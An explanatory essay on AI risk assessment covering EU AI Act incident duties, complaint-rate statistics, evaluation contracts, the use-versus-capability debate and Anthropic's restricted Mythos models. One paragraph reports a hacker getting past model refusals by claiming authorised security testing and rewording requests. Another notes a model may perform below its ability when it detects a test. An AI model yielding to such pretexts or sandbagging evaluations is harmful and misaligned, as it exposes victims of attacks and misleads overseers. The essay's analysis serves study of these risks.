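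*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting an incident, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Within these limits, a provider must normally report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first.

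The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replacing a faulty model before then might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The provider can still protect people in the meantime by suspending the system.

If the ranking counted as high-risk and unlawfully disadvantaged women, this could be a serious incident even though a recruiter made the final choice, because the definition includes indirect effects. Mistakenly misranking one qualified applicant probably would not count as one. Most errors in this example would therefore never be reported to an authority, so the employer has to find them through its own reviews.

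Reports normally go to a national authority. Under the Omnibus, a provider that built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on reports instead to the European Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions. An employer that had become the provider by adopting another company's assistant for ranking would usually report to the national authority.

Guidance on what counts as a serious incident is unfinished. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

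The duties will apply to recruitment systems from December 2027, when the rules for Annex III uses take effect. Makers of regulated products may have less time. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI covered by Section A of Annex I, two years before the main requirements for those products.

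### Complaint counts and rates

An organisation that collects incident reports will want to compare them, and raw counts are misleading. Exposure, in incident statistics, is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. Suppose the assistant's provider receives 12 complaints about adverts and 4 about rankings. Adverts look like the bigger problem until the provider divides by the number of uses:

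12 ÷ 60,000 = 0.2 complaints per thousand adverts

4 ÷ 5,000 = 0.8 complaints per thousand rankings

The rate for rankings is four times the rate for the other use. There were only 16 complaints, so the difference could be due to chance, though this is not very likely. If both uses had the same rate, four or more of the 16 complaints would concern rankings about 3% of the time.

The complaint rate also depends on whether it is measured per ranking or per application. If each ranking covers 300 applicants, 5,000 rankings cover 1.5 million applications, and 4 complaints are fewer than three per million applications. A recruiter deciding whether to run a ranking needs the rate per ranking, while an applicant would care about the rate per application.

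Neither rate includes errors that nobody reports. Suppose people complain about half of the errors in adverts but only one in a hundred of the errors in rankings, because applicants don't see the list. The true rates would then be 0.4 and 80 errors per thousand uses, a 200-fold difference. To correct for this, the provider needs an independent estimate of the share of errors that lead to complaints, for example from checking a random sample of rankings.

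### The evaluation contract

Regulators of self-driving cars have met the same difficulty on a larger scale. California has required companies to report disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving stops and a person takes over. The US road safety regulator collects crash reports. Both sets of reports help detect problems, but people also use them to rank companies, a purpose they were not designed for.

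*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four mismatches between compliance data and the claims people base on it. The table also applies them to the ranking.

| Mismatch | Self-driving cars | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the measure is not the ability in question | Few disengagements do not prove safe driving | Few complaints do not prove accurate ranking |
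| Exposure: the opportunities to fail differ | A larger fleet has more chances to crash | A busier team has more chances to misplace someone |
| Domain: the conditions differ | Results from one city may not hold in another | Results for warehouse staff may not hold for managers |
| Capture: the recording differs | Companies differ in what they can learn about a crash | One team logs every override and another logs none |

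Better data can fix one mismatch in a comparison without fixing the others. Lin and colleagues discuss a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, which compared their crashes with benchmarks for human drivers. Knowing the mileage solved much of the exposure problem, but the validity of the comparison still depended on whether the human benchmarks came from similar roads and conditions.

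Waymo had the fullest records, but its involvement raised another issue because it also had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues want operators to take part, since outsiders often lack the data, but ask operators to disclose their methods and allow independent checks.

Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what would have to be true for the data to support a particular claim. The evaluator begins with the claim and then decides what to measure, instead of looking for a use for whatever the logs contain. For the employer, a contract might read as follows:

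- **Claim:** for warehouse posts, the assistant misses no larger a share of qualified applicants than recruiters do without it.
- **Outcome:** an applicant who meets every requirement in the advert but whose CV no recruiter reads.
- **Exposure:** all applicants who meet every requirement, whether or not they complained.
- **Domain:** warehouse posts at this employer, with the current model version and the usual deadline.
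- **Capture:** independent readers judge random samples of CVs from vacancies with and without the ranking, using the same instructions.
- **Governance:** someone outside recruitment chooses the samples and keeps the results.

The employer could not support this claim with complaints, no matter how many it collected. Complaints would still help find faults, and a single credible one may be enough reason to investigate.

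Lin and colleagues have proposed the contract but not tested it, and they leave open how well it would work outside self-driving cars. Writing one takes little effort, though, and the employer may discover before the rankings start that it isn't keeping a record it will need. For example, if it didn't log which CVs recruiters opened, it couldn't recover that information six months later.

### Incidents in the news and in company filings

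An assessor can also learn from failures at other organisations, though the public record is patchy. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three public databases with what companies had told US investors. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

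The researchers had AI models sort both the incidents and the risks in 18,229 company filings into 24 types, and checked samples against a human coder's classifications. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Half of these incidents (950) were of a type that the company did not disclose before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves.

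These figures don't show that companies broke the law, because a harm can be serious for the person affected but too small to matter to investors. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, for example through disinformation. Disclosure has also become much more common. The share of incidents of an undisclosed type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

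Readers may learn very little even from a disclosed risk. The researchers counted Microsoft's general warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as covering a later incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Companies that only deployed a system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for those that only provided it. An employer that buys its AI tools therefore can't expect to learn much from the filings of other customers.

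The part of the study most relevant to assessing use is a label in its codebook, which tells coders how to sort incidents. Coders record whether harm arose within the system's intended purpose or from misuse, and whether a deployer, a user or a third party misused it. Harm from errors or bias during normal use counts as within the purpose. If the provider sold the assistant only for drafting, the recruiters' ranking would count as misuse by a deployer, even if the software worked as designed.

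Allmendinger and colleagues do not report how the 9,001 incidents divide between the two. They report that 43% fall into a category called malicious actors and misuse, but this covers deliberate harm such as fraud and cyberattacks. It would leave out a well-meaning recruiter, so the figure can't be used in place of the missing split.

All three databases depend heavily on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. It also favours incidents that make a good story and leave evidence, such as a chatbot threatening a student, who can show a journalist the message. It is more likely to miss a job applicant whose CV nobody opened, because the applicant usually has no evidence of it. The databases also don't record how often people used each system without harm, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

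## Whether use is the right basis for assessing risk

The employer could assess the ranking after recruiters had started using it because the first mistakes, though bad for the applicants, left time to prevent more. An assessor can't count on having that time with a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a weapon. Researchers and policymakers therefore disagree about whether to judge AI mainly by how people use it or by what it can do, assessed before anyone uses it.

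### The case for judging use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as a manager's email might. The harm comes from the file, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To be sure that the model never helped with phishing, its developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

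Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, an email filter can check the links in a message no matter who or what wrote it.

A more recent hacking case supports their point about context. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how one man hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round each refusal by rewording his request. Real security testers ask for much the same things, so a model strict enough to stop him would also have obstructed them.

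Gerlach applies the same reasoning to regulation in *The case of the EU AI Act*, an opinion article written before the Act was adopted. She argues that a general-purpose system's wide abilities don't always make it high-risk, because the risk depends on where and how people apply it. She wants users to assess the risk in their own contexts, with documentation from developers. This works for the ranking, which the employer understands best. But an employer can't reasonably be expected to test whether the model behind its writing assistant could also help someone make a virus.

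Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. They write mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that developers should make models refuse to produce them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and the harder question is which risks to address in the model and which in the system or its setting.

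### The case for judging capability

The methods described so far depend on learning from experience, which fails if the first serious incident is a disaster. The 3 ÷ n rule of thumb also works for periods of time. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a model causes a disaster less than once in ten years, an assessor would need thirty years without one, but providers replace their models within months.

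Risk also depends on how quickly harm happens and whether it can be undone. The employer can go back and reread the CVs, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it has started to spread. An attack on software could be over before anyone noticed a change in use at a monthly review.

Monitoring is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can read suspicious requests and close accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a possible advantage of closed models. If the provider publishes the weights, people can run copies on their own machines, where they can remove the safeguards and the provider can't see what they do. The decision to publish may therefore be the last chance to control access.

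A capability test can also cover many uses at once. In the earlier formula, a deployed system's behaviour depends on the model M, its scaffolding S and its context C. An assessor of severe risks wants to know the greatest harm that any combination of these could cause:

worst case(M) = max over S and C of harm(M, S, C)

If a model can't help anyone design a virus, changing how it is used won't alter that, so assessors can skip that risk in every deployment. But it is hard to show that a model can't help. Testers try only some of the possible prompts and tools, so the model may be much more dangerous than their worst result suggests. Someone may also make an old model more dangerous by giving it better tools, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test.

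The maximum also leaves out how likely the harm is. Most people who could write a phishing email never do, and a would-be bioterrorist needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as information. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. In 2024 they reported that the marginal risk was low for open models that automatically detect software flaws. This can change as models improve, so anyone who relies on the finding needs to test new models' capabilities regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor want adversarial testing to give early warning of new capabilities.

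Another objection to restricting capable models, from Uren, is that others soon catch up. On structured cybersecurity tasks, Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, was competitive with closed models released about two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren wants governments to spend less effort on restricting models and more on securing computers.

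He is probably right that restriction can't work forever. But even a few months' delay is useful if software makers repair flaws in the meantime, and restricting a model doesn't prevent anyone from improving security. Delay is much less useful where nothing like a software patch exists, as with many possible biological threats.

### The Mythos Preview decision

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for the decision. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

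Anthropic restricted the model because of its capabilities, but did so by limiting who could use it and for what. A skill that helps a browser's developers fix it can also help a criminal attack it. By choosing its customers, Anthropic obtained some of the context that a model can't get from a prompt.

Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, did not require it to restrict the model. Under those rules, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic was sensible to act on a danger outside that list, but the restriction depended on the company's judgement. A developer under more commercial pressure might have released a similar model without breaking its own rules.

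Anthropic also had an interest in describing its model as powerful, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. On this index Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

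The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main gains in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

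On balance, the review supports Anthropic's caution about exploits, but gives less support to the idea that Mythos Preview transformed the search for flaws. Sceptics had noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. However, some of them were comparing it with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and some of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. A few weeks without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

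On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version as two products with the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and a weaker model answers those instead. The weaker model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for approved users. An assessor who looked only at the underlying model would give both products the same rating, although a stranger can do much more harm with one than with the other.

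Outside participants in a bug bounty tested for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method for getting round the safeguards in general. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent such methods completely and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. To help with detection, it keeps all requests to these models for 30 days, including those from business customers. The case for releasing Fable 5 thus depended partly on monitoring how people use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept the split between general and restricted versions in September.

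At launch, the safeguards also affected researchers with harmless questions, because the weaker model answered most questions about biology and chemistry. Judging whether that was too cautious requires information about use, specifically how many of those researchers needed the stronger model.

### Capability duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. It classifies systems mainly by intended purpose, but sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category based on high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

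Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission, and it may argue that its model does not present systemic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised thresholds of this kind as arbitrary, and training computation is a poor measure of danger. Its advantage is that a provider can estimate it before training ends, and so learn early that better tests are needed.

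Even the Act's capability category takes some account of use, because the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it reaches at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The evaluation must include adversarial testing. Open-weight models in this category are not exempt. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how providers can comply. Its safety chapter covers risks from loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers that sign it commit to assess these risks before releasing a model and to monitor the model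 afterwards.

These duties would not have helped the woman in 140th place. The model behind the writing assistant could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still rank her CV badly. The employer also could not tell from a perfectly fair ranking whether the model could help a hacker.

### Choosing where to intervene

An assessor can avoid the general dispute by starting with one harm and identifying the steps needed for it to occur. A change to the training data, the model, the application or the surrounding rules may prevent one of those steps. The table gives possible measures for three harms.

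| Place | Fake sexual images of real people | Phishing | Unfair ranking of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove abusive images before training | Little effect, because phishing looks like ordinary email | Look for biased hiring decisions in the training data |
| Model | Refuse to make sexual images | Refuse only obvious requests | Test whether a name changes the ranking |
| Application | Block tools built to undress people in photos | Check links and attachments | Read a sample of low-ranked CVs |
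| Policy | Make websites remove images when victims report them | Prosecute senders | Give rejected applicants a second reading |

For fake sexual images, safeguards in the model are a good place to start because the image is harmful as soon as it is generated. A model can't determine whether the person in a picture consented, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider a general refusal to produce nudity a worthwhile compromise. Refusing to write emails would block far more legitimate use. Websites still need to remove images that people make with other models, and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires them to do so after a victim's request.

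The organisation that controls part of the chain may not be the best judge of what to do there. A model developer can filter images, but groups that support victims know more about what abuse looks like and have less reason to play it down. When an AI system ranks job applicants, the employer controls the workflow, but applicants could tell the employer which mistakes matter most.

### Harms that no single deployer sees

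Judging each use separately also misses harms that spread across many organisations. Suppose a qualified woman applies to five employers, each of which uses software that misplaces 4% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five misplace her is

0.04⁵ ≈ 1 in 10 million

Suppose qualified applicants each apply to five employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 4% of them. If the models make mistakes independently, nearly every applicant gets a fair assessment from at least one employer. If all five employers use the same model and it always makes the same mistake about the same person, 4% of applicants, or 1 in 25, get no fair assessment at all. Each employer would measure the same error rate in both cases.

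Real mistakes would overlap less than this, because employers write different adverts and prompts and receive different applications. But even if only half of the model's mistakes were repeatable, 2% of qualified applicants would still be misplaced everywhere. An employer can't discover this from its own records, because it doesn't know where else people applied.

A regulator or researcher could look for the problem by sending the same test CVs to many employers' tools. The model's developer could also test for it once for all the employers. A model-level test is useful here for an ordinary harm as well as a catastrophic one, because the repeated mistakes come from the shared model.

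Organisations that rely on the same model can also lose access to it at the same time. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

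A customer that had assessed its own use of Fable 5 perfectly could still have lost the model that evening. Few customers can have depended on it after three days, but a similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year could interrupt a lot of work at once. Each deployer can plan for a few weeks without its model, but it can't easily find out whether its suppliers and competitors all plan to switch to the same replacement.

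### Harms that are hard to count

Other critics object to managing AI harms as risks, whether the assessor starts from use or capability. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that this approach works best for countable harms. Wrong doses of medicine are fairly easy to count, but a loss of dignity or privacy often isn't. The rating in the worked example has the same weakness. It includes a count of forty misplaced applicants a month but no measure of what it means to apply for a job and have no person read the application.

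Numbers can also hide a choice about values. When US regulators had only animal studies of a food substance that might cause cancer, they used a factor of one hundred to apply the results to people. Kaminski treats this as a policy decision that looked like a scientific one. A statistician can tell the employer how many CVs to read, but the employer makes a similar policy decision when it chooses how many missed candidates to accept before it stops a pilot.

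Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, because nobody can calculate how likely or how serious the harm would be. The release of a very capable open-weight model may be an example. A regulator could then take precautions before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous, but this would sometimes block a model that would have done more good than harm.

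Kaminski's most important criticism for the employer is that risk regulation usually aims to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should use it at all. An employer that follows every step of the assessment may spend months improving the ranking without considering whether software should rank people for jobs. Kaminski adds that such regulation often gives injured people no compensation, so an employer may respond to an applicant's complaint by improving the upload page without compensating her.

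These criticisms don't justify abandoning numerical estimates. Without one, nobody would have known about the forty applicants, and an employer that refuses to count errors doesn't treat applicants with more dignity by doing so. Risk-based law can also forbid a use outright. The AI Act, for example, bans social scoring. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety purposes.

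Before paying for any tests, the employer can similarly ask whether it would want to use the ranking if the ranking made no more mistakes than a recruiter. Some applicants and recruiters may say no because they think a person should read every application. If the employer agrees, it can instead advertise more narrowly, hire another recruiter or limit the number of applications, and it won't need to measure the ranking's error rate.
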